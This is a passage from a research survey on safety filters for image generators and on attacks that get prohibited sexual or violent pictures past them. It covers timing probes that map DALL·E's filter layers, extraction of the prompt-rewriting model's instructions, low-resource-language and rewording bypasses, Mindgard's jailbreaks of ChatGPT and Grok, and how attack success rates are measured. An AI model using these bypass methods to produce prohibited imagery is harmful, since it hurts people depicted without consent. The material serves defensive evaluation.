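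*Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) looks for unsafe regions in a picture and alters only those, so the user still gets the rest. It checks the picture only if a classifier has first scored the prompt as unsafe. Pictures from prompts that pass the classifier go unchecked, so the method shares the weaknesses of prompt checkers.

Some prohibited content also appears only when the regions of an image are viewed together. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a syringe and white powder, which are harmless apart but suggest drug use together. They collected 51 such pairs, five of them sexual, and found that image filters missed many of the resulting pictures. A service would therefore need to check both the individual regions and the whole picture.

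### Training on generated images and known misses

Qu and colleagues tried to fix the weakness they had found by training LLaVA further on 80% of their collection. On the remaining 20%, the new model, PerspectiveVision, had an F1 of 0.844 across all categories, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. It also became much more robust, with an average accuracy of 95% under small perturbations.

The gain was smaller on five collections from other sources. The paper gives averages of 0.836 for PerspectiveVision and 0.830 for GPT-4V, but the five separate results average 0.815 and 0.789. PerspectiveVision scored 0.675 and GPT-4V 0.577 on MultiHeaded's collection, the only one of the five made up of generated images. Both scored about 0.99 on the collection devoted to nudity, which consists of real images. Training on generated images plausibly helps a classifier detect sexual ones among them, but none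 of these outside tests measured this separately.

A simpler classifier on top of CLIP scored 0.859 on the held-out images, slightly better than PerspectiveVision, but only 0.365 on the moral-image collection used for Q16. A filter's results on images from the same source as its training data are a poor guide to how it will do on images from other sources.

After each round of training, Xu and colleagues collect the images that SafeVision misclassified and have GPT-4o examine them. If an image shows a kind of content that the policy doesn't define, GPT-4o adds a definition. Four vision-language models, including SafeVision, then vote on which images to keep for the next round.

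SafeVision's accuracy was 92.0% on one test collection and 91.3% on another, which Xu and colleagues report as 8.6% and 15.5% better than GPT-4o. The second result is better evidence, because people labelled that collection by hand. For the first, the researchers kept a harmful image only if four models put it in the same category, and they had built SafeVision on one of those models. That removed many images that SafeVision would have found difficult. The voting between rounds may have a similar drawback, because it could remove images with a context shift, which a filter can learn the most from.

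A filter may also learn only its training examples instead of the general problem. Zhang and colleagues trained detectors on some of their unsafe pairs, and the detectors did worse on pairs they hadn't seen. Xie and colleagues' collection could help developers of image checkers in the same limited way, since a harmless scene can vary in far more ways than 36,000 images can cover.

### The cost of a vision-language judge

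Classifying 1,000 images with GPT-4V took Qu and colleagues about 50 minutes and cost $20, or 3 seconds and 2 cents per image. At that rate, a service that made a million images a day would have paid $20,000 a day. GPT-4V's overall F1 was 0.61 when it was asked only to classify the image as safe or unsafe, and 0.71 when the prompt included definitions and an instruction to disregard its own standards.

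Newer models are faster. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured both speed and the ability to follow a policy. They paired 265 images with different policies to make 2,000 cases, on which guessing would be right about half the time. Almost every image was permitted under some policies and prohibited under others. For example, a policy for medical education might allow nudity that a policy for families would block.

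| Judge | Accuracy, all policies | Accuracy, second half of the test | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.0% | 90.0% | not given |
| PolicyShiftGuard (7 billion parameters) | 78.1% | 69.9% | 0.16 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 78.3% | 5.96 seconds |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 68.9% | 1.04 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-4B, with reasoning | 62.8% | 61.4% | 20.29 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 53.5% | 1.07 seconds |
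| Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning | 52.3% | 51.8% | 0.09 seconds |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 50.7% | 0.28 seconds |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8% | 50.2% | 0.13 seconds |

Gemini did better than PolicyShiftGuard on the second half of the test, which used policies unlike those in PolicyShiftGuard's training. The small model's overall lead therefore comes from policies similar to the ones it was trained on. The results show that an operator can't rewrite a policy and assume that the checker will follow it. Because the test used borderline cases across seven kinds of risk, its accuracies don't measure how well a model recognises plain pornography.

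Reasoning raised Qwen's accuracy by about 10 percentage points but made each decision more than 200 times slower. Models that return only a label avoid this delay. Xu and colleagues report that SafeVision takes about 300 milliseconds, though elsewhere in the same paper they give a figure of less than 100. The label-only model in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* was about 150 times faster than the reasoning model it was compared with and more accurate on text, but it produced more false alarms on images.

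An image checker can't produce its final result until the picture is ready, so its whole running time is added to the user's wait, whereas a prompt checker can run while the generator is working. A delay of a second may still be tolerable to someone who has already waited for a picture.

Commercial filters built on large models can also be bypassed. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) reports that cheap, simple changes to an image got prohibited content past all three commercial moderation services it tested, and that the attacker didn't need to know how the services worked.

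## Layered filters in commercial services

An outsider who tests a commercial image service usually sees either a picture or a refusal, and the refusal may come from any of several filters. In *Exposing the Guardrails*, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) worked out how OpenAI arranged the filters in DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. They relied mainly on how long each service took to refuse a request and on which prompts one model refused and the other accepted. OpenAI has since shut down both models, but the researchers expect most of their methods to work on other services.

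### Telling the filters apart

The researchers took 42 prompts from earlier studies, including those on prompt dilution and SneakyPrompt. They prepared each one in 27 languages and with each of three prefixes (short instructions placed before the prompt), for a total of 3,402 requests. The prompts also covered violence, politics and other topics, so none of the results are for sexual content alone.

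Checking a prompt against a word list is almost instant, while an image checker can run only after the picture is generated. A very fast refusal therefore suggests an early, simple filter.

The researchers chose 25 words that DALL·E 2 refused and wrote a misspelled version of each. The service refused all the correctly spelled words within 0.25 seconds. It also refused the misspelled ones, but always took longer. It probably used a blocklist that caught exact spellings, followed by a slower filter that caught the misspellings.

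DALL·E 3's fastest refusal took 1.07 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for DALL·E 2. Most of its refusals came within 5 seconds, but a small group came at around 12.5 seconds, slightly later than most successful pictures. Villa and colleagues attribute the late group to an image checker.

The researchers could check this in ChatGPT because its website sent users' browsers internal messages that it never displayed. These messages showed when a language model had finished rewriting the prompt and when the picture was ready. In 362 requests with harmless prompts, a cut-off at 4.8 seconds separated the two stages with five mistakes. The researchers then provoked 40 error messages. Those that cited the content policy mostly came before the cut-off, while those that reported a technical problem all came after it. Some of these "technical problems" were therefore probably refusals by an image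 checker. The researchers reported the leak to OpenAI in October 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged it three days later.

If DALL·E 3 had kept all of DALL·E 2's filters, it should have refused every prompt that DALL·E 2 refused. Of 84 prompts sent to both, DALL·E 2 alone refused 8 and DALL·E 3 alone refused 11. DALL·E 2 also refused 23 of 100 rewritten prompts from which DALL·E 3 had already made pictures. Some of these differences may arise because the two models draw the same prompt differently, and an image checker may block only one of the pictures. But 23 cases are probably too many for this to explain them all.

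Villa and colleagues conclude that DALL·E 2 relied on a blocklist and similar conventional filters, and that DALL·E 3 relied on the language model that rewrote its prompts. The contrast was probably less sharp, because OpenAI's 2023 *DALL·E 3 System Card* also lists blocklists for the newer model, along with classifiers such as the company's moderation service. Villa and colleagues had ruled out the moderation service because DALL·E 3 accepted 19 requests that the service flagged. But they sent their main set of requests through the developer interface, and the card describes checks on ChatGPT conversations, so both accounts may be right. Response times can show where a filter sits but are weak evidence of what kind of program it is.

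### The rewriting step and two gaps

DALL·E 3's language model expanded short prompts into detailed descriptions, mainly to improve the pictures. Villa and colleagues found that it also toned down harmful requests. They measured this with OpenAI's moderation service, which gives a text a score between 0 and 1 in each of 11 categories of harm. If M_O is the list of scores for the original prompt and M_R the list for the rewritten one, the change in harmfulness is

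(|M_R| − |M_O|) / |M_O| × 100%

Suppose a prompt scores 0.6 in one category, 0.8 in another and 0 in the rest, so |M_O| is 1. If the rewritten prompt scores 0.12 and 0.16 in those two categories, |M_R| is 0.2 and the change is −80%. The theme is unchanged because both scores fell by the same proportion. For the 33 English requests that DALL·E 3 accepted, the median change was −84% and the mean was −64%.

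The researchers also got the language model to reveal its instructions, which covered public figures, artists' styles and copyrighted characters but not sexual content. If the instructions were complete, any softening of sexual prompts came from the model's general training. A lower score doesn't prove that the picture was milder, since DACA works by describing a prohibited scene in neutral words.

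One of the two gaps they found was uneven language coverage. DALL·E 3 accepted 1,750 of the 3,402 requests (51%), but apparently only 33 of the 126 in English (26%). Acceptance tended to be higher for languages with few pages on the web. The language model had probably seen too little text in these languages to apply its training reliably.

A model may also accept a request it barely understands and then draw something harmless, so Villa and colleagues used the MultiHeaded classifier to classify the pictures. Prompts in one language produced more than 2.3 times as many harmful pictures as prompts in English, and prompts in another produced more than 1.4 times as many. These ratios are imprecise because English contributed at most 33 pictures.

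The other gap was a mismatch between the language model and the image generator's text encoder, which largely ignored some grammatical distinctions that the language model recognized. A sentence could therefore satisfy the language model's rules and still produce the prohibited picture. In an open version of CLIP, two sentences with opposite meanings had a cosine similarity of 0.956. This mismatch is a variant of the filter-generator discrepancy, with the rewriting model in place of the filter. Villa and colleagues demonstrated it on the rules about public figures and copyright, not on sexual content, and give no success rate.

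### Six countermeasures

Villa and colleagues propose six repairs, which they describe as relatively inexpensive:

1. Realistic delays. When a filter refuses a request, the service draws a random time from the response times of successful requests and waits until then before it replies. Ordinary random delays would not be enough, because an attacker could repeat the request and compare the shortest times.
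2. Redaction of the rewritten prompt. The service deletes the rewritten prompt from the chat model's memory of the conversation once the generator has used it, so that no user can trick the model into revealing it. It can restore the text when a user asks for a variation of the picture.
3. Multilingual awareness. The service translates prompts into a language that its filters handle well before checking them. A language model can do this step by step to improve accuracy. The lasting solution is training data that represents more languages.
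4. A cache of refusals. The service stores each refused prompt for a limited time and refuses it immediately if it comes back. This disrupts measurements that depend on repeating a request, and it saves computation.
5. Less information for the browser. The service sends users' devices only what the interface needs, and no internal messages.
6. The same filters for old and new models. Developers build filters as separate modules and add each improvement to older models as well, so that attackers can't learn from the differences or use the weaker model.

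The researchers tested only part of the first proposal. They found standard probability curves that fitted the time DALL·E 2, the DALL·E 3 developer interface and ChatGPT took to answer successful requests. The disguise would still be imperfect, because an image checker may take longer to refuse a request than the time drawn from the curve. If the service wrongly refused a harmless request, the user would also have to wait ten seconds or more to find out.

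Four of the six measures (the delays, the redaction, the cache and the reduced messages) mostly hide how the filters work. They would make the system harder to measure but would not help any filter recognise a prohibited request. Hiding this information could still be useful, because the response time roughly indicates how many filters a prompt has passed, and an automated search could use it to tell a near miss from a complete failure. However, SneakyPrompt succeeded on DALL·E 2 without any such information.

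Google's practice differs from two of these proposals. Google Cloud's developer documentation lists codes that identify the kind of content a filter blocked and whether it was in the prompt or the image. Developers of legitimate products need these codes to deal with false alarms, but the codes also mean that an attacker may not have to time anything. And according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, which covers Gemini models in general, the company doesn't update the configurable content filter for a model version after releasing it. Customers probably value the stability, but they get improvements to the filter only when they change models.

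### What OpenAI and Google document

OpenAI describes three points at which it can block a request to ChatGPT Images 2.5, its generator from September 2026. A language model first checks the request against the company's policies. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about policies and the intent behind a prompt, then checks all the text and any uploaded pictures that reach the generator. This second model also checks the finished picture before the user sees it. For edits, the system considers the uploaded picture and the prompt together, since each may be harmless on its own.

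OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows how much each filter layer contributed in the previous version. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce many kinds of prohibited pictures, let the generator finish each picture, and then determined which filters would have stopped it. A model judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus as the verdict.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
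|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Prohibited pictures among them | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Prohibited pictures caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Prohibited pictures caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Prohibited pictures caught by at least one layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Prohibited pictures missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed pictures as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

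The filters did much worse in thinking mode, but about as few prohibited pictures got through as without it. OpenAI explains that it trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones, as DALL·E 3's rewriting model had often done. Fewer prohibited pictures therefore reached the image check, and those that did were probably harder to recognise.

Two layers help most when they fail on different requests. If their errors were independent, the share that both missed would be the product of their miss rates, which is 2.9% in standard mode (12.7% × 22.8%) and 12.0% in thinking mode. The actual shares were 3.9% and 12.5%, so the errors were close to independent. Of the prohibited pictures that the image layer missed, the prompt layer caught 69% in standard mode and 46% in thinking mode, somewhat less than the share it caught of all prohibited pictures. These results hold for a fixed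 set of prompts, but an attacker who keeps changing a prompt is looking for requests on which both layers fail.

OpenAI reports separate results for sexual content for Images 2.5. It tested two versions of the new model, Sunburst and Flare, and compared them with Images 2.0.

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Prohibited picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
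| Images 2.5 Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

These percentages fit a set of 193 prompts in which one, two and four prohibited pictures got through. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in this column is statistically significant. With one failure in 193, the true rate on such prompts could be as high as about 3%. Automated labels may also contain errors.

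Across all kinds of content, Sunburst blocked 21.9% of the prompts and answered 77.0% with a safe picture. It blocked a much larger share of sexual prompts. OpenAI (2025) published a rate of wrongful refusals for the GPT-4o generator, but the company gives none for either version of Images 2.5, so it isn't clear how many permitted requests the filters stop.

Google describes a similar arrangement but gives fewer numbers. The model may decline a request, a filter may block the prompt, and another may block the picture. Google Cloud says it checks both the prompt and the picture for sexual content, but only the prompt for vulgar language. Its rules forbid sexually explicit content and separately name non-consensual intimate imagery.

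Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the safety documentation for the generator also known as Nano Banana 2, adds measures from earlier stages of development. Google filtered the training data and trained the model further with human feedback. Specialist teams then tried to make it break the rules, and evaluators from outside the development team also assessed it. The document gives no success rates for these tests, so outsiders can't compare Google's protection with OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of such documents, lists a newer version, Nano Banana 2.1, from October 2026.

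Both companies also put an invisible watermark called SynthID in their images. It can help establish later that an image came from an AI system, but it doesn't prevent anyone from making a sexual image.

### Outside tests in 2026

Companies choose their own test prompts, so outside tests are a useful check. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined what ordinary users could achieve with plain language, without special software or access to a model. The study tested Gemini, Qwen 2, OpenAI's Sora and Stable Diffusion 1.4, and reported attack success rates of up to 74.47%.

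That figure is the highest result across all the models and methods, not a success rate for Gemini or any other named commercial service. The researchers compared their methods with older automated ones on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has few safeguards. The best plain-language method averaged 71.50%, compared with 86.56% for the best automated one. Three automatic classifiers judged the pictures, and the prompts covered violence as well as nudity.

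This comparison counted an attempt as a success if at least one of four pictures was prohibited and passed the filters. If the four pictures from a prompt are independent, a rate of 71.50% means that between 27% and 71.5% of single pictures succeeded. It would be 27% if all prompts were equally likely to work, and 71.5% if each prompt either always worked or never did. The result still shows that someone without technical skill can get fairly close to the success of an automated attack on a weakly protected model. *RISE*, which also repeated PGJ, is more informative about success rates on current commercial services.

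Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, published no rates but found failures in services in public use. In June 2026, its researchers told the BBC that they could make the latest public version of ChatGPT produce sexualised and violent pictures. According to the BBC's report, which Capital FM republished as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, some of the pictures showed nudity and sexual posing, and the people in them were AI-generated adults.

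Mindgard had sent its findings to OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. The researchers believe that OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but that the block was easy to get around. After the BBC contacted the company, OpenAI said it had introduced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". Mindgard reported that further small changes still produced concerning pictures.

Similarly, after Mindgard's earlier work on nude deepfakes of real people, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the researchers showed the BBC a new image they had made by another method. This is the more serious finding because such images harm people who never agreed to them.

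In July, Mindgard reported that its approach also worked on Grok, the chatbot from SpaceXAI, and produced pictures of nude women. Axios's *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* describes a video of the method still working a few days before publication. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt, but Mindgard replied that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. SpaceXAI did not respond to Axios's request for comment. The company warns in its terms of service that Grok may produce sexual situations in response to some prompts, so it is less clear than with ChatGPT which pictures broke the company's rules.

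The two accounts of Grok are compatible. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a journalist who tried ten times would have a 60% chance of seeing only refusals, while a researcher who tried 50 times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Without knowing how many attempts Mindgard made, nobody can tell how often its method works.

### A patch and a new bypass

A patch can be useful even if someone later finds a new bypass. It may have stopped the original prompt and many close variants, which is worth doing if the prompt is circulating online. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on evaluating AI models who was not involved in Mindgard's work, described the contest to the BBC as "a game of cat and mouse".

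The ChatGPT case suggests that the weakness was in the image check. According to Axios, Mindgard's prompt never explicitly requested sexual or violent content, so a prompt checker had little to detect. The image check should have been the more important layer, because it doesn't depend on how someone words a request. OpenAI described its patch as a measure against a type of prompt, and Capital FM mentions further protections that discourage the model from responding to it. If OpenAI had fully repaired the image check, rewording the prompt would not have helped. This is an outsider's inference, and OpenAI may also have changed the image check without making it catch every picture.

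The image check's policy is also difficult to apply. OpenAI's guidance for ChatGPT prohibits erotica but makes exceptions for scientific, historical, news and artistic contexts, among others. A checker that blocked all nudity would be easier to build and harder to get past, but it would also refuse permitted requests.

Mindgard's findings are compatible with the low failure rates that OpenAI reports, because those rates describe a fixed set of prompts, while an attacker can vary a prompt until one version works. In the Images 2.0 test, 0.9% of pictures got through. If each version of a prompt independently had that chance of success, at least one of 100 versions would succeed about 60% of the time. Real versions are not independent, so the figure is only a rough guide.

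Extra filter layers mainly increase the number of attempts an attacker needs, and each failed attempt gives the provider a chance to notice. Villa and colleagues suggest watching for accounts that send many similar requests with alternating refusals and successes. They warn that a well-funded attacker can spread requests over many accounts, and that such monitoring creates privacy risks for other users.

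## How attack success is measured

Published success rates for the SneakyPrompt attack range from 0% to 100%. Yang and colleagues reported that it bypassed Stable Diffusion's own checker on every request and DALL·E 2's filter on 57%. Jin and colleagues later measured about 7% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with two other filters, and *RISE*, which retested several attacks in 2026, found no success on DALL·E 3. These figures may all be correct, because the researchers tested different systems with different prompts and defined success differently.

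In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain when two attack success rates can be compared. Their examples come from language models, but the argument applies equally to image generators. They treat a measured rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds. That probability depends on what counts as success, which requests the attacker makes, and the conditions of the attack, such as the number of attempts. Two rates are comparable if both studies accurately estimate the same kind of probability.

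Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial in which doctors report three-year survival under an old treatment and two-year survival under a new one. A higher survival rate under the new treatment wouldn't show that it was better, because the rates cover different periods. A larger sample wouldn't fix this, and neither would a confidence interval, which accounts only for chance variation.

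### The choice of prompts

Many papers take their test prompts from I2P, whose labels Jin and colleagues' annotators found unreliable. The original labels class about 830 of I2P's 4,703 prompts (17.7%) as sexual, while the annotators classed 122 that way. The annotators judged 36.3% of the prompts harmless or irrelevant and classed another 35.1% as copyright infringements, a category the original labels didn't include.

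Harmless prompts distort the two common rates. They raise the bypass rate, because a good filter lets them through, and lower the attack success rate (ASR), because they usually produce no prohibited images. A filter that blocked every prohibited request in I2P and passed everything else would still have a bypass rate of 36%.

Annotators who judge a prompt by its wording may be too lenient, since a harmless-sounding prompt can produce a nude picture. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* judged the images instead and still found I2P weak. Only 32% of the images made from I2P's prompts showed any kind of risky content, compared with 74% for the benchmark's own prompts. The benchmark had an advantage because it excluded prompts that failed to produce a risky picture on two generators. An attack tested on its prompts therefore starts from a much higher base rate of risky images than the same attack tested on I2P.

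Other collections are more uniform. Jin and colleagues' annotators classed all 200 of the prompts written for SneakyPrompt as sexual.

The generator also affects the rate, even without a filter. Of the sexually explicit prompts in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, 97.6% produced a risky picture on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only 20.8% did on PixArt-alpha, whose developers seem to have suppressed such content in the model itself. A low ASR on PixArt-alpha would therefore be weak evidence that a filter added to it works.

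### Attempts and denominators

Write p_i for the chance that a single picture from prompt i succeeds. A study that makes one picture per prompt measures the average of p_i. A study that makes k pictures, and counts the prompt as successful if any of them succeeds, measures the average of

1 − (1 − p_i)^k

The number k varies widely. It was two in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, three in *RISE*, and four in the comparison by Mustafa and colleagues. It was apparently 30 when the *RISE* researchers retested RPG-RT, a 2025 attack that trains a language model to rewrite prompts. If every picture had an independent 5% chance of success, these rules would give very different rates:

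| A prompt counts as successful if | Measured success rate |
|---|---|
| its only picture succeeds | 5.0% |
| either of two pictures succeeds | 9.8% |
| any of three succeeds | 14.3% |
| any of four succeeds | 18.5% |
| any of 30 succeeds | 78.5% |

Converting one rate into another requires knowing how success is spread over the prompts, as with Mustafa and colleagues' figures. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful text prompts through a language model at different sampling temperatures, which control how random the replies are. Except at the highest temperatures, the average success rate per attempt hardly changed, but the spread of success across prompts changed a great deal.

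The retest of RPG-RT on DALL·E 3 used 33 prompts with 30 queries each, or 990 queries in total. According to NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, 17 of the 33 prompts succeeded (52%). According to a stricter judge, three of the 990 images did (0.3%). The paper sets these two figures side by side, although the first is a share of prompts and the second a share of images. Three images can come from at most three prompts, so changing the judge lowers the share of successful prompts from 52% to at most 9%. The rest of the drop comes from dividing by queries instead of prompts.

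RPG-RT's published success rate on DALL·E 3 was 31.33%, measured on ten hand-picked prompts. If each prompt was queried 30 times, that would be 94 successes in 300. The sample would then have a reasonable number of images but only ten different requests, so a few easy prompts could account for most of the successes.

### Passing the filters without a prohibited picture

Jin and colleagues avoided many of these problems by testing five attacks under the same conditions. They used 400 prompts, 50 from each of eight categories of prohibited content, with GPT-4o-mini as the prompt checker and MultiHeaded as the image checker. GPT-4o judged the pictures, and people checked its judgments. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and, in the last column, for the newer FLUX.1.

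| Attack | Bypass rate | ASR | Human-confirmed ASR | Human-confirmed ASR, FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 57.00% | 8.25% | 8.00% | 4.50% |
| PGJ | 51.75% | 5.75% | 5.50% | 2.75% |
| SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 7.00% | 6.75% | 8.00% |
| MMA | 4.75% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 4.25% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.00% | 0.50% |

DACA and PGJ have bypass rates seven or eight times as high as SneakyPrompt's. But on Stable Diffusion 1.5, only about one in seven of the DACA prompts that passed, and one in nine of the PGJ prompts, produced a picture that people confirmed as harmful. Both attacks reword a request in harmless terms, and the generator apparently often drew the harmless thing described.

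The three attacks have similar human-confirmed ASRs. With 400 prompts, the 95% confidence interval is about 5.7% to 11.1% for DACA, 4.7% to 9.6% for SneakyPrompt and 3.7% to 8.2% for PGJ. These ranges overlap too much to rank the attacks, and SneakyPrompt had the highest rate on FLUX.1. The results also don't show how well the attacks work for sexual images, since only 50 of the 400 prompts were sexual and the paper doesn't break the successes down by category.

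Oddly, the bypass rate and the ASR are identical on all seven generators for SneakyPrompt, MMA and Ring-A-Bell, so every prompt that passed the filters produced a picture that GPT-4o judged harmful. This could happen with SneakyPrompt if the benchmark recorded a pass only when the search succeeded. It is harder to explain for MMA, whose prompts are finished before they reach the generator. The researchers may have counted passes differently for different attacks, in which case the bypass rates aren't comparable even within this table.

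The human-confirmed rate is not higher than the ASR in any of the 35 combinations of attack and generator, which suggests that people checked only the pictures that GPT-4o had flagged. Such a check would remove false alarms but miss any harmful pictures that GPT-4o had not flagged.

GPT-4o made few false alarms in this test. People confirmed 32 of the 33 DACA pictures it flagged on Stable Diffusion 1.5. *RISE* found that judges do much worse on pictures from well-protected commercial services.

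### Testing the judges

*RISE*, a paper by four researchers at the AI security company White Circle, tests the programs that other papers rely on as judges. The researchers labelled about 1,300 generated images from several services and used the labels for the test. Each annotator rated an image as "no or weak violation", "borderline" or "explicit violation", and only the last counted as a success. Some images had three or four annotators each.

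They agreed only moderately on nudity, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 to 0.57, depending on the service. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators would agree on 40% of images by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 70%. Some of their disagreements are between "borderline" and "no violation", and these don't affect the success rate because both labels count as failures. For hateful, violent and self-harm images, kappa was only 0.24 to 0.38, which is one reason the researchers based their main comparison on nudity.

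The collection includes 189 images from DALL·E 3, of which people rated 53 as explicit. The next table shows how many of these images each judge would have rated as explicit, based on the precision and recall figures in the paper.

| Judge | Images flagged (of 189) | Apparent success rate | Explicit images found (of 53) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 53 | 28% | 53 | – |
| NudeNet | 6 | 3% | 4 | 67% |
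| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 10 | 5% | 6 | 60% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 24 | 13% | 6 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 29% | 37 | 67% |
| Q16 | about 111 | 59% | 30 | 27% |
| InternVL2 | about 120 | 63% | 42 | 35% |

The measured success rate for the same images ranges from 3% to 63%, depending on which judge labels them. NudeNet found only 8% of the explicit images. InternVL2, a vision-language model, found most of them, but about two thirds of its flags were false. Q16, which was not designed to detect sexual content, was no more precise than a judge that flagged images at random, which would have a precision of 28%. Gemini, given the researchers' written criteria, came close to the human rate, partly because it wrongly flagged 18 images and missed 16, so its errors nearly cancelled out.

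NudeNet did much better on Leonardo.Ai, where it found 55% of the explicit images, with a precision of 88%. The likely reason is that a strict service's filter has already removed the pictures that are easiest to recognise. The explicit images that remain have all passed one image checker, so they are more likely to pass another. A judge that works well on an unfiltered open model can therefore fail on a commercial service.

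The paper's summary slightly overstates how poorly NudeNet performs. It gives NudeNet's recall on well-protected services as 4% to 8%, but the paper's table lists 12% for an older version of Nano Banana and 24% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Even 24% is far too low for a classifier used to judge whether attacks succeed.

A judge's threshold can affect the reported success rate as much as the choice of judge. On a similar set of 177 images from DALL·E 3, Gemini flagged about 70 at a threshold of 0.7 but only five at 0.8. All five were explicit, but the higher threshold missed 48 other explicit images.

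At a threshold of 0.7, six other recent models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1-mini, agreed with Gemini on 75% to 84% of 582 sexual-content images. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 were unusable as judges because each refused or failed to score more than 240 of the images. Such refusals are a problem for automated tests because a careless program might record them as "not prohibited".

The test somewhat favours Gemini because the researchers used Gemini's own scores to choose images for the main nudity set and included a disproportionate number with high scores. Most images from a real attack would have low scores, and any explicit ones among them would count as misses. Gemini's recall in practice is therefore probably lower than the 70% in this test.

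### Attacks trained on a bad judge

A judge's errors matter more when an attack learns from its verdicts. *RISE* examines three methods that train a language model to write prompts and reward it whenever a judge flags the resulting picture. These methods can therefore reward the model for producing harmless pictures that the judge mistakes for prohibited ones.

This seems to have happened with a method called Curiosity. The image classifier that supplied its reward counted 100% of its attempts as successes, while Gemini counted none. For FGPI, another of the three methods, the number of successes fell from 55 of 75 prompts (73%) to 5 (7%). FGPI's inventors had reported a success rate of 85.71% on DALL·E 3. The researchers tested Curiosity and their own version of FGPI on an open generator behind OpenAI's moderation service, so their results don't directly contradict that figure.

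All three methods improved when the researchers used Gemini's classifications as the reward. The share of images that Gemini classified as explicit rose from 0% to 13.0% for Curiosity, from 2.9% to 8.3% for FGPI and from 0.3% to 1.7% for RPG-RT, which they tested on DALL·E 3. Some of the weakness therefore came from the training signal rather than the methods themselves. People didn't check these figures, so part of the gain may again come from Gemini's mistakes.

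The researchers trained Curiosity and FGPI with the moderation service set to block an image at a score of 0.85. When they lowered this threshold to 0.05 and left everything else unchanged, both methods' success rates fell to 0%. A success rate for "FLUX.2 with OpenAI's moderation" therefore can't be interpreted unless the threshold is also reported.

### Older attacks on DALL·E 3

The researchers also repeated SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt, which mixes fragments of words from several languages. On the open models used in the original papers, the attacks succeeded 100%, 96% and 92% of the time, compared with published rates of 100%, 100% and 96%. On DALL·E 3, all three had a human-confirmed success rate of 0%.

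Differences between the targets probably explain these zeros. Bad judges can't, because each method's own judge also found no success on DALL·E 3. The open models had weak protection, while OpenAI could change DALL·E 3's filters at any time, including to block prompts that researchers had published. The clearest case is PGJ, which had a bypass rate of 60.5% in Huang and colleagues' original test. The retest used a different date, rewriting model and definition of success, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the different result.

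The meaning of a 0% success rate also depends on the number of attempts. The researchers tested SneakyPrompt with about 200 prompts. If none of 200 independent attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. They also sent 2,048 of the published prompts from DREAM, another attack, to commercial services. Gemini scored 0.8% of these as successful on DALL·E 3, which is within that limit, and none on GPT-Image-2.

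### Rates confirmed by people

The researchers' own attack, also called RISE, uses a language model to search for general prompt-writing strategies instead of improving one prompt at a time. The researchers generated three pictures from each prompt and counted the prompt as successful if at least one was explicit. The table gives the results for female nudity. Its last column assumes the three pictures are independent.

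| Service | Prompts flagged by Gemini | Prompts confirmed by people | Share of flagged prompts confirmed | Success per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.4% | 13.3% | 55% | 4.7% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.8% | 9.5% | 60% | 3.3% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.1% | 3.3% | 65% | 1.1% |
| Leonardo.Ai | 46.1% | 40.1% | 87% | 15.7% |

For DALL·E 3, dividing 13.3 by 24.4 gives a precision of 55%, lower than Gemini's 67% on the labelled images. A prompt with three pictures has three chances of a false alarm, and a search guided by Gemini's scores will tend to collect prompts that Gemini gets wrong.

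The rate per picture, p, follows from the rate per prompt:

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.133, so p = 1 − 0.867^(1/3) ≈ 0.047

Someone who sends one of these prompts once has a 4.4% to 13.3% chance of getting an explicit picture. The chance is at the low end if each successful prompt produced exactly one explicit picture, and at the high end if each produced three.

The first three rows of the table give the attack's success rate after a search had picked out the five best strategies. That search took 2,500 pictures on each service. On DALL·E 3, human reviewers confirmed only 5.2% of the search prompts as successful, and the rate across both stages was about 8%. The table's higher rate is more relevant to a provider worried about attackers sharing a working strategy, while the combined rate better reflects the effort of finding one. For Leonardo.Ai, the table gives the rate during the search because the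 researchers didn't run the second stage there.

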